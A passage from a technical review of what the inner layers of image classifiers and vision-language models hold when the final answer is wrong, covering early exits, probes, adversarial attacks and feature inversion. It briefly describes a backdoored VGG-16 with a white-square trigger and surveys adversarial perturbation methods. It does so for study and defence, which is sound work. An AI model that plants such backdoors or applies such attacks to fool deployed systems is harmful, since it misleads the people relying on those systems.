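An early classifier can also be right for a poor reason. Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, show photographs of birds that their early classifiers labelled as airplanes, apparently because of the blue sky, sharp edges and grey silhouettes. If the same cues led an early classifier to label a real airplane correctly and the final classifier then got it wrong, the case would count as destructive overthinking, although the early layer may have held nothing about airplanes beyond a grey shape against the sky.

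### Choosing a layer without knowing the answer

The 16-percentage-point figure for VGG-16 depends on a hypothetical oracle that knows the true class and picks whichever prediction matches it. A usable system needs a rule for choosing between predictions without knowing the true class.

Kaya and colleagues tried stopping the network at the first internal classifier that gives its top class a probability above a threshold. If no classifier reaches the threshold, the system outputs the most confident of the seven predictions. At the best threshold, this raised the frozen VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.4%, a gain of 1.8 points compared with 16 for the oracle. The average gain over the four networks was 0.9 points on Tiny ImageNet, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 14, 13 and 4 for the oracle.

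They also write that early exits improve accuracy by up to 8%. That appears to be the relative gain from 58.6% to 63.4%, which they got by training VGG-16 jointly with its internal classifiers.

The rule recovers so little because the correct internal predictions have low confidence. On images with destructive overthinking, where an internal classifier is right but the network's final answer is wrong, the internal classifiers gave the true class a probability of about 0.3 on average, compared with about 0.6 for their other correct predictions. The readable evidence for the true class is therefore usually weak in these cases.

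Wołczyk and colleagues tried to combine the predictions instead of choosing one. In their system, each internal classifier also receives the scores of the one before it. A weighted geometric mean then merges all the predictions so far, which means that a class needs some support from every classifier to score highly. To measure how much was left to gain, they defined hindsight improvability. For internal classifier m, this is the share of its errors that at least one earlier classifier got right:

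HIₘ = |wrong at m, and right at some n < m| / |wrong at m|

It is the oracle count again, so it has the same weakness. It also tends to grow with depth simply because later classifiers have more predecessors.

Wołczyk and colleagues' figures for VGG-16 also don't agree with each other. They write that a network with independent internal classifiers could avoid over 60% of its mistakes, and that this would raise its accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%, but that rise would remove only 40% of the mistakes. Their VGG-16 with independent classifiers scored 71.5% on CIFAR-100. Kaya and colleagues' results for that dataset imply that 43% of mistakes could be avoided, which is closer to the lower figure. Wołczyk and colleagues' combined system reached 73.6% on CIFAR-100, about a fifth of the way from 71.5% to 82.9%. On full ImageNet with ResNet-50, it reached 76.3%, compared with 75.8% for independent classifiers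 given the same amount of computation.

In a different experiment, Kaya and colleagues observed a genuine late loss of the correct class. They used a VGG-16 with a backdoor, meaning that it had been trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the network itself 12%. The confidence rule raised the accuracy from 12% to 84%. Early exits can therefore work very well when the network loses the correct class at the same depth for many images and the earlier predictions are confident. On ordinary errors, the same rule raises accuracy by one or two percentage points at most, which suggests that most of them don't follow this pattern.

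### Using disagreement to detect errors

Disagreement between layers might reveal that something is wrong, even if one can't tell which layer is right. Kaya and colleagues measure this disagreement with a confusion score. For each of six internal classifiers, they add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the final classifier's. Suppose the final classifier gives ice cream 0.8, banana 0.1 and everything else, treated as a single class, 0.1, while an internal classifier gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. To get the confusion score, they sum these totals over all six internal classifiers and rescale the result so that the training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

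For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average confusion score was −0.29 when the network was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Only 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct answer, whereas the network gave 24% of its errors a higher probability than it gave the average correct answer.

The comparison that makes confusion look like the better warning sign isn't quite fair. A useful alarm has to miss few errors without going off on too many correct answers, and setting both alarms at the average correct answer doesn't give them the same false alarm rate. For example, if most correct answers have a probability near 1 and a few have a much lower one, most lie above the average, so fewer than half would set off the probability alarm. A fairer comparison would fix the false alarm rate and count how many errors each measure catches.

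An alarm may also respond to difficult pictures instead of errors, and even a perfect one wouldn't identify the true class. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that a detector trained to predict errors from the hidden layers of object-counting models had mostly learned to recognise crowded scenes, where the models make more errors. The confusion score isn't trained to predict errors, but internal classifiers would probably disagree more on cluttered pictures too.

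### Vision transformers

Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, repeated the oracle count on DINOv2, a vision transformer, using 16 datasets. They trained a separate small classifier on the class token at each of the model's twelve layers, then counted how many of the images misclassified at the last layer were classified correctly at one or more of the other eleven. The share ranged from 18% on ImageNet to 76% on MNIST and STL-10. They conclude that information about the class is often present outside the final layer.

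Much of that range reflects the number of classes. Four of the datasets have ten classes, and their shares are 67, 69, 76 and 76%. Eleven random guesses among ten classes would include the right one 69% of the time. On a set of tissue images with two classes, the share was also 69%, although eleven coin flips would almost always include the right answer. On those images, the first layer's classifier was right on 1,794 of the 4,202 errors and the eleventh layer's on 1,070. With two classes, any prediction that differs from a wrong answer is right, so the first layer's higher count is unlikely to mean that it holds more information about the tissue.

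Di Salvo and colleagues argue that disagreement between layers does not by itself explain the effect, because the layers corrected more errors on datasets where their scores disagreed less (r = −0.77). However, Di Salvo and colleagues measured disagreement only on images that both layers got wrong. With two classes, two wrong layers must have chosen the same class, so datasets with few classes would tend to have both low disagreement and many corrections by chance.

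Chance explains less of the result on ImageNet, because eleven random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one only 1.1% of the time. The last layer's classifier got 10,971 of the 50,000 images wrong, and at least one earlier layer's classifier was right on 1,964 of them. Most of these corrections come from the eleventh layer, just before the last, which accounts for 1,356. None of the first six layers corrects more than 15.

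In the same data, the prediction changes from right to wrong for 1,356 images between the eleventh layer and the twelfth, which is the last. It changes from wrong to right for 10,667, nearly eight times as many.

Di Salvo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the last layers of three separate networks: DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The best of these scored 78.1% on ImageNet, the same as DINOv2's last layer, and an oracle choosing among the three would have scored 85.1%. The oracle would therefore correct 32% of the best classifier's errors, compared with the 18% that DINOv2's eleven earlier layers could correct. CLIP recognising a picture is not evidence that DINOv2 held the correct content. Some of the corrections by inner layers may likewise occur only because a second classifier makes different mistakes.

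A larger readout also corrects many of these errors using only the last layer. Simple ways of merging the twelve layers' predictions helped little or not at all. Over the 16 datasets, the best single layer scored 89.5%, averaging the predictions scored 88.4%, and learning a weight for each layer scored 89.7%. Di Salvo and colleagues did better with a larger readout that takes the class tokens of all twelve layers as input. It reached 91.4%, which closes 45% of the gap between the best single layer and the oracle's 93.7%. The same kind of readout reached 90.7% with only the last layer. On ImageNet, the original small readout scored 78.1%, while the larger one scored 81.7% with the last layer and 82.0% with all layers.

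Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from reading the last layer better. The small classifiers compressed the class token into 128 hidden units before choosing among 1,000 classes, which may have made information about the correct class look lost in many images when it was still there. For fine distinctions, by contrast, adding the earlier layers raised accuracy from 75.4% to 79.6% on aircraft models and from 75.0% to 79.3% on traffic signs. These gains are the best evidence in the study that inner layers hold information about the class that is hard to read from the last layer.

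DINOv2 was trained without labels, so in all these cases the "final answer" comes from a classifier that the researchers added. It shows what one can read from the last layer, not what a trained image classifier would have answered. Di Salvo and colleagues also tried their method on transformers trained with labels, where combining layers gained at most about 1.7 points over the best single layer. With one version of CLIP, the gain was more than 6 points.

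The hidden layers of a transformer trained to classify can be tested without training new classifiers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the network's own final classifier to the class token at each earlier layer. The predictions therefore can't reflect something that a separately trained classifier learned but the network didn't. However, the final classifier is fitted to the last layer's format, so if it fails on layer 6, that layer may still contain the class in another form.

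### When the label is in doubt

All of these counts rely on the dataset's labels being correct. If a label is wrong, a correction by later layers can be counted as destructive overthinking. For example, ImageNet labels some tigers "tiger cat". If an internal classifier answers "tiger cat" for one of these images and the network's final answer is "tiger", the later layers are counted as having destroyed a correct answer, even though "tiger" is right.

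Wrong labels matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy score, because mislabeled images are concentrated among the recorded errors. The networks in Kaya and colleagues' study got about 7.5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. If, hypothetically, 2% of the labels were wrong and the networks correctly identified the content of every mislabeled image, those images would make up about 27% of the recorded errors.

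Photographs with several objects, such as the one with the washing machine and the cat, pose a different problem. If an early classifier answers "washer" and the final one "tabby", the case counts as a loss, although the network may only have changed which object it names. Kaya and colleagues suspect that some of their 46 images contain elements of more than one class. This may be common among ordinary errors, since annotators often found the feature behind a wrong answer in the photograph.

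A better count of destructive overthinking would need people to list every class visible in each misclassified photograph. It would include only images where the final answer is not on the list but an internal classifier's answer is. Kaya, Wołczyk, Di Salvo and their colleagues all scored against a single label per image. Using full lists could lower their figures, or raise them slightly, because an internal classifier that named a second object in the photograph would count as right.

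### Vision-language models as classifiers

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, show some much larger gaps between what their hidden layers hold and what they answer. These models typically have an image encoder, often CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A small network called a projector then converts the encoder's activations into input for a language model.

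Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, asked LLaVA1.5-7B what was in each ImageNet validation picture. Its answer contained the correct class name for 22.8% of them. This scoring is strict, because "a dog" counts as wrong for a golden retriever. The best method of comparing the probabilities the model gave to all 1,000 class names reached 47.6% accuracy. A linear probe on the model's last layer reached 77.1%, and a linear classifier on its CLIP encoder reached 85.2%.

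These figures come from one probe on one layer, so the probe did not have many chances to be right. Even when the model uses its best method, the probe is right and the model is wrong on at least 77.1 − 47.6 = 29.5% of all pictures. Since the model gets 52.4% wrong, the class is readable in the last layer for at least 56% of its errors. The loss before that point is much smaller, about 8 percentage points between the encoder and the last layer. A probe that used only the last position in the text, from which the model produces its first word, scored 76.9%, so the content reaches the position where the model has to use it.

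The probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that LLaVA recognised these pictures but failed to name them. The probe learned which activations go with which class from ImageNet's labelled training pictures, whereas LLaVA had seen few examples of many of these classes. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA was right on 82.7% of pictures from classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but on only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. When they trained only the projector on ImageNet, the accuracy of LLaVA's written answers reached 85.7%, so the language model could use the visual content once training had connected it with the right names.

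*VLMs Need Words* (2026) supports this explanation with a more controlled test. It reports that models do much better on things they can name than on things they can't, even when probes find enough information about both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

Missing names can't explain every failure. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six visual tasks, including one that requires matching a marked point in one picture to the corresponding point in another. The models often scored no better than chance. Probes on the visual activations at every layer were about as accurate as the image encoder alone, so the information was still there throughout the model. Fu and colleagues place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret what it receives, whereas retraining the projector was enough for Zhang and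 colleagues' classification task.

Language models can also make up for poor visual input. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how far three CLIP-based models could combine information from different parts of the picture before it reached the language model. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. As with the last layer of DINOv2, later stages can repair deficiencies in a representation as well as lose information.

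Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, try to separate errors where the model lacks the needed visual evidence from errors where it has the evidence but doesn't use it successfully. Their probes test for both the object in question and its correct attribute, such as colour, material or shape. The researchers estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for mistakes by the probes, their lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Allowing for these mistakes makes the method a considerable advance on counting whether any layer was right. The study concerns questions about attributes, though, and an image classifier that has to choose among 1,000 similar objects may fail for other reasons.

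In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the attention patterns in a model's deep layers to find the parts of a picture that held evidence for the right answer, then masked the input to emphasise them. This improved accuracy in several families of models without retraining, so at least some of the errors could be corrected with information already inside the model. But masking also removes distractions, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had worked out the right answer before the intervention.

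## Reading the class of adversarial images layer by layer

The 1 vs. 2 tests on adversarial images did not compare them with the same photographs before the attack. Some later studies make this comparison by reading the class from each layer for both versions of a picture. If a readout detects the panda in the original but not in the perturbed copy, the perturbation must have caused the difference.

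In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) asked what a network's inner layers hold when an attack makes it label a car as a tortoise. The layers might hold a shell's pattern, the car's wheels and doors, or neither.

### Probes at every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They froze the network, attached a linear probe to every layer and trained each probe for one pass through the training images. Unlike Alain and Bengio's probes, these received every activation in the layer. The researchers then perturbed 128 images with an output attack at a budget of 8/255 and ran the probes on the original and perturbed versions.

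On the originals, the probes become more accurate from layer to layer. On the perturbed images, they do almost as well through most of the network, and their accuracy collapses only in the last few layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also show that the average probability the probes give to the target class stays low until the last few layers, where it rises. With 128 images, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 4.4 percentage points, so a small decline in the middle layers could go undetected, but not a collapse.

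The result means less for the early layers than for the later ones, because early probes are often wrong on the originals too. Suppose an early probe is right on 40% of the originals and 38% of the perturbed copies. The attack has hardly affected it, but it still misses the true class of most pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that a picture of a dog attacked to look like a car keeps predominantly dog-like features in its intermediate layers. Their curves support this best for the layers just before the collapse, where the probes work well on the originals.

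Their description also doesn't make it entirely clear whether they first fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or trained only the probes. If they trained only the probes, the "final answer" under attack came from another probe, on a network that had learned a different set of classes. The curves would then show how probes at different depths respond to an attack on the last probe, which is slightly different from showing at which layer a trained classifier loses the correct class.

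### Attacking one probe and reading the others

In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one inner layer at a time. For each of layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, they perturbed 512 images, again within 8/255, to make the probe on that layer fail. They then read the class from all the other layers.

The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero every time, but attacks on an early, middle or late layer mainly reduced the accuracy of probes in the same part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough division into three groups of layers, with little transfer of attacks between them.

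This experiment shows that the early layers are not inherently robust. Their probes keep working under an ordinary output attack because the attack does not target those layers. An attacker who does target them can make the probes wrong on every picture with the same budget.

It also shows that a probe's failure doesn't prove the layer has lost the correct class. If a perturbation drives an early probe to 0% accuracy while later probes still classify the images correctly, the early layer must have held the information in a form its own probe could not read. Similarly, when an output attack causes the last few probes to fail, those layers could still contain the true class.

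*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a second, nonlinear classifier trained on the activations of a network's last hidden layer. When the perturbation budget reached 0.12, the network switched to a wrong answer, but the second classifier continued to give the true class. However, the second classifier's training data included perturbed images with their correct labels, so it may have relied on traces of the attack.

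The lack of transfer between layers is somewhat surprising, since perturbations made for one network often fool another that was trained separately, and one would expect two layers of the same network to have at least as much in common. Perhaps the perturbation exploits the particular weights of one probe and does little to what the layer represents. One could check this by training two probes on the same layer with different halves of the data, then attacking one and reading the layer with the other. If the second probe still read the class correctly, the lack of transfer would be due to differences between the probes rather than between the layers.

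### Nearest neighbours as a readout

A nearest-neighbour readout has no trained weights. The experimenter stores one layer's activations for a set of labelled reference images, finds the k reference images whose activations are closest to those of the test image, and lets them vote. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, write the score of class c for image q as

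s(q, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{cᵢ = c} / Σᵢ wᵢ

where cᵢ is the class of the i-th closest reference image, 1{cᵢ = c} is 1 if that class is c and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of its vote. The weights can all be 1, or fall with rank (1/i) or with squared distance. If the five nearest neighbours are dog, dog, car, dog and car, in that order, "dog" scores 0.60 with equal weights and 0.77 with weights that fall with rank.

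A nearest-neighbour readout usually uses Euclidean distance, which counts every activation equally, whereas a linear probe can learn to ignore activations that have nothing to do with the class. A perturbation that changes many irrelevant activations could therefore give an image quite different neighbours without affecting a linear probe on the same layer.

In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) applied this readout to four layers of VGG-16, with 200 reference images per class. They don't name the attack or the dataset beside their main figures, but the numbers match the results they give elsewhere for the one-step attack on MNIST with ε = 0.3, or about 77/255. They also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and clips the total change to the allowed limit after each one.

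| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| One-step attack | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |
| PGD | – | 18.5% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The one-step attack lowers the network's accuracy by 80 percentage points. The readout's accuracy has already fallen by 26 points at layer 4, 54 at layer 7 and 72 at layer 10. This is nearly the opposite of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's curve, in which accuracy barely drops until the end of the network.

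The readout at layer 4 is right on 95.5% of the originals, so weak early readouts can't explain the decline. But it works so well because MNIST is easy. In Asadi and colleagues' map of the raw pixels, the perturbed digits still lie among others of their own class. The perturbation budget is also nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison with the probe experiment in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, which also used CIFAR-10 and 8/255. For each class and each residual block, they averaged the activations of all the training images and scaled the average to length 1. They then assigned each test image to the class whose average pointed in the most similar direction. They attacked all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of AutoPGD, a refinement of PGD.

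The attack reduced the ResNet-20's accuracy from 92% to 5%. Of the nine blocks examined, only the second, third and fourth gave a correct readout for more than 35% of the perturbed images. Random guessing would score 10%, so these blocks hold some readable information about the true class. From the fifth block onwards, the readout was less accurate than in the fourth. A vote among the three best blocks was right on only 44% of the images, and the same three blocks in an ordinary ResNet-18 gave a similar result, 46%.

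### Attacks that stop early and attacks that don't

The network may lose the correct content at a different depth for each attack. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) asked whether an attacked image drifts slowly away from its class, jumps to the wrong one at some layer, or goes wrong only in the final step. They trained two small networks on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and attacked each in four ways. One attack, PGD, limited how much any pixel value could change, with limits of up to 0.15 on MNIST and 0.05 (about 13/255) on CIFAR-10. Each of the other three kept a different quantity small: the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes, or the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

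For each attacked image, they looked for neighbours among training images of just two classes, the true class and the one the network had answered. They used selected pairs of classes with about 100 attacked images each, and recorded the share of neighbours from the true class.

In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the true class. Under PGD, almost all of them came from the wrong class after several layers of the CIFAR-10 network and of the MNIST network without convolutions. In the convolutional MNIST network, this happened only at the end. Images from the attacks that minimised the sum or the length of the perturbation often had more neighbours from the true class even near the last hidden layer, although the network misclassified them. Under the attack on single pixels, a small majority of neighbours eventually came from the wrong class.

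The difference between the attacks is probably better explained by when each one stops than by the size of its perturbations. The single-pixel attack ends as soon as the network answers wrongly, and the length-minimising attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true class for as long as the budget and the number of steps allow, so it carries the image well past the point where the answer changes, and the representations in the inner layers shift too. Size does not account for the results on CIFAR-10. The PGD perturbations had an average length of 1.46, seven times the 0.21 of the length-minimising attack, but the perturbations that changed only a few pixels were longer still, at 2.19, and moved the neighbours much less than PGD did.

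If so, an experimenter can make the true class seem to survive longer by choosing a gentler attack.

### Support for the wrong class on ImageNet

Most of these experiments use tiny pictures and ten classes, but Carrara and colleagues worked with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their first study used OverFeat, an older ImageNet classifier, and in the follow-up, *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, they read twelve layers of Inception-v3. They wanted to detect adversarial images, so they measured the support in each layer for the class the network had predicted. That class is correct for an original picture and wrong for an attacked one.

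The researchers started from 1,000 photographs that people had labelled with ImageNet classes, dropped those that Inception-v3 misclassified, and attacked the rest with a budget of 16/255 and randomly chosen target classes. One attack took a single step and the other took twenty. Each test image had 1,000 neighbours, drawn from the ImageNet training images. At each layer, the researchers checked how well the predicted class's score separated attacked pictures from genuine ones, with the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common. A result of 50% means that the scores don't separate the two groups at all.

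| Layer of Inception-v3, from early to late | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| maxpool_5a | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| mixed_5d | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| mixed_6b | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| mixed_6d | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| mixed_7a | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| mixed_7b | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| mixed_7c | 74.5% | 52.8% |

The figures in the last column are low at the top and bottom for different reasons. In the early layers, even a genuine picture has few neighbours of its own class, so there is little to compare. By mixed_6d, genuine pictures have many more neighbours of their own class, and most attacked pictures have clearly fewer neighbours from the target class than genuine pictures of that class do. At mixed_7c, the last of these layers, a picture that the classifier labels "Chihuahua" because of the attack has about as many Chihuahuas among its neighbours as a genuine Chihuahua does.

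So the target class becomes stronger over the last few modules of Inception-v3, and the largest increase is the last one. The target's probability also rises late in ResNet-152, and in the 1 vs. 2 tests on Inception-v3, attacked images resembled the target more than the true class only in the late layers. The one-step attack also produces a wrong label, but even in the last layer many of its images are still far from typical pictures of that class.

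None of these figures shows how far into the network the true class remains detectable, because Carrara and colleagues didn't count the neighbours that belonged to it. An attacked picture with little support for the target at mixed_6d might have had many neighbours of its true class or a mixture of unrelated ones.

The OverFeat results show that whether such a curve rises or falls can depend on how the activations are processed. For one attack, which searches for a small perturbation that gives the target class, Carrara and colleagues compared the raw activations and found a separation of 71, 76 and 77% at three successive layers. When they reduced the activations to the 256 directions in which they vary most and rescaled these to have equal variance, the figures became 87, 68 and 64%. Separation now fell with depth instead of rising, although the network, pictures and attack were the same.

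### Where the curves disagree

| | Network and images | Attack | True class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | Output attack, 8/255 | Readable until the last few layers | Rises in the last few layers |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoPGD, 8/255 | Above 35% only in blocks 2 to 4 of 9 | Closer in the last blocks |
| Asadi and colleagues | VGG-16, MNIST | PGD, 77/255 | 18% at layer 7, below chance from layer 10 | Not measured |
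| Pócoš and colleagues | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | PGD, up to 13/255 | In the minority after several layers | In the majority after several layers |
| Carrara and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet classes | Twenty steps, 16/255 | Not measured | Normal level of support only at the last layer |

The results of all five studies are consistent with the wrong class dominating by the end of the network. They differ on how early the true class stops being readable. The two studies in the first two rows of the table differ most, even though they used the same dataset and attack budget.

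The readout is one likely reason, because a class average is a much cruder tool than a trained probe. Sun and colleagues' figures could be low in the later blocks even if a probe would still find the true class there. The networks also differ. ResNet-152 was pretrained on ImageNet and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan enlarged the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. If the attack was applied to the small versions, as is usual for this dataset, each perturbed pixel became a smooth patch about seven pixels wide, which gives the attacker less control over the fine detail that early layers detect. Running both readouts on both networks would show how much each factor matters.

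The curves are averages, so they also don't show whether the loss is abrupt for a single image. The average would fall smoothly even if each image switched class at a single layer, as long as that layer varied from image to image. The steep drop in ResNet-152 is more informative, because an average can only fall steeply if many images change at about the same depth.

Pócoš and colleagues tried a second measure that makes distances comparable across layers of different sizes. They approximated each attacked image's activations by a mixture of nearby training images, mixed the corresponding pictures in the same proportions, and measured how far the result was from each of the two classes. In the MNIST network without convolutions, the mixtures moved gradually towards the wrong class. In both convolutional networks, most of the change came in the last few hidden layers. Where the change happens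 therefore seems to depend on the network, and on CIFAR-10 it seems to come somewhat later by this measure than by the neighbour count.

A layer's readout can also stop giving the true class before it starts giving the target. If a ten-class readout is right 20% of the time, its wrong answers could all be the target, or they could be scattered over the nine other classes. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) examined the 75 nearest training images at each layer and found that, in the lower layers, attacked images had neighbours from more classes than ordinary images did. This suggests that an attacked image first resembles several classes, before any one wrong class dominates. It also means that an attack on the output can leave some trace in early layers, even if a good probe can still read the true class there.

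Asadi and colleagues' figures for PGD indicate that the later layers favour wrong classes over the true one. The readout was right on 7.6% of images at layer 10 and 4.8% at layer 13, whereas neighbours unrelated to the digit in the picture would give the right answer about 10% of the time. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) compared the network's output logits for CIFAR-10 images before and after an attack. The true class's logit fell in 99.69% of cases, while the wrong class's logit rose markedly and those of the other classes barely moved.

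The ResNet-152 experiment is the only one in the table that tracks the probabilities of both the true class and the target through a whole network without excluding the other classes. The true class's probability falls and the target's rises at nearly the same depth. This is the best evidence that an output attack can leave the true class readable until shortly before the answer, but it comes from 128 small images and one network.

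The same result is unlikely on ImageNet, where many classes differ only in fine detail. With three blocks of ResNet-50 remaining, Alain and Bengio's probes could identify the class of only about half of ordinary ImageNet images. For the other half, an attack that disrupted only those three blocks would remove the true class before such a probe could identify it.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

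Newer studies of vision transformers mostly measure how much the activations change, not whether the class is still readable. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared the activations of original and attacked images block by block. The attack affected only a small share of activations in layers 0 to 2, but its effect spread in layers 3 to 8, reaching 30 to 40% of activations under the study's looser criteria. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) similarly found differences between original and attacked images in convolutional networks before the last convolutional layer. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found such differences clearest in the deepest layers.

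These results are compatible with the late loss in ResNet-152. A third of a layer's activations could change without affecting the directions that a probe uses to recognise a dog, while a small change in those directions could reverse the probe's answer.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, which applies the network's own final classifier to each layer of the ViT-B/16 model, comes closer to the right test. However, its "adversarial" images are blurred or noisy pictures whose distortions weren't chosen to fool the network. After the model was fine-tuned on such pictures, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer on average, among images for which it emerged at all. Blur also destroys fine detail that a good adversarial perturbation leaves visible, so we can't assume the result holds for attacks.

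For CLIP, the evidence is even less direct. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the blocks of a standard CLIP, one after another, with those of a version fine-tuned on adversarial images. Most of the gain in robustness came with replacing the shallow blocks. This shows where a robustly trained network suppresses the perturbation, but not where an ordinary one loses the class. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits CLIP's activations at a single layer to undo an attack, and reports that editing layer 6 works far better than editing earlier or later layers. The true class must be recoverable from layer 6 for many of the attacked images, but whether an edit succeeds also depends on how the later layers process it.

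Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained probes on every layer of ViT-B/16 for CIFAR-10. They report how well the probes resist attack when their outputs are combined by a voting rule called CrossMax. Some of the combined answers remained correct at attack budgets of 5/255, while the last layer alone failed at around 3/255. Some of the transformer's layers must therefore be harder to fool than its last one, or at least hard to fool all at once. We can't tell from the combined score which layers those are, or how deep into the network the true class stays readable when an attack targets the output.

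## Reconstructed images and individual units

A probe returns only a class, so when it fails on a perturbed photo of a panda, it can't show whether the layer still holds the animal's outline or the bamboo behind it. Two other methods can show more. One reconstructs a picture from a layer's activations, and the other finds the images that most activate a single unit, here meaning one feature map. Their results seem to disagree on misclassified images. Pictures reconstructed from the logits often resemble the original photo, but a unit that seems to detect birds' heads can be highly active on attacked pictures that contain no bird.

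### Searching for a matching picture

Feature inversion reconstructs a picture by search. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a layer's activations for the new picture, h(x), match its activations for the original photograph, h₀. They look for the picture x that minimises

C · ‖h(x) − h₀‖² / ‖h₀‖² + R(x)

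The first part measures the mismatch. R(x) is an image prior, a penalty on pictures that don't look natural, and C sets the balance between the two. The search needs a prior because a layer discards information, so many different pictures produce nearly the same activations. This very simple prior keeps pixel values in a normal range and penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-16. They recovered the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. Reconstructions from later layers, before the fully connected ones, kept details of the particular photograph but became increasingly blurry. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers showed similar parts in a different arrangement, sometimes with several copies of the same animal at different sizes. Even the logits preserved some details of a photograph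 of a fox. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), the earlier paper that this work extends, reports that even very deep layers captured distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class.

With a suitable C, the network gave the reconstruction the same label as the original more than 80% of the time in most cases. This held even for deep layers, where a reconstruction can closely match the original by the network's measure but look very odd to people.

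Thirteen people also compared reconstructions made with different strengths of the prior and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. For the deepest layers, they clearly preferred a strong prior. So the prior contributes most to reconstructions from the late layers, where the true class is also most likely to be missing.

### Decoding the logits

A penalty on sharp differences can't add a fox to a picture, but it isn't enough to produce a convincing photograph from 1,000 logits. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, called a decoder, for this purpose in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*. The decoder takes the logits and 120 random numbers and produces a 64 × 64 pixel picture.

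The decoder learns by competing with a third network, the discriminator, which tries to tell real photographs from generated ones. The discriminator gives a picture x and a list of logits z the score

D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a list of features it computes from the picture, and w₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The part with w₁ measures whether the picture looks natural, and the part with W₂ measures whether it fits the logits. The decoder learns to produce pictures that score highly on both.

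Teterwak and colleagues trained decoders for Inception-v3 and for two versions of ResNet-152, a standard one and a robustly trained one, which had learned from adversarial images with their correct labels. On new photographs, the decoders recovered colours, textures and backgrounds, but not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs, and 76.5% of the time they judged the robustly trained ResNet-152's reconstruction closer to the original than the standard version's.

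The reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that these mistakes come from badly placed boundaries between classes, not from wrong content in the representation. On this view, the logits for a misclassified photograph of a panda still contain enough information to reconstruct a recognisable panda, but the largest logit belongs to the wrong class.

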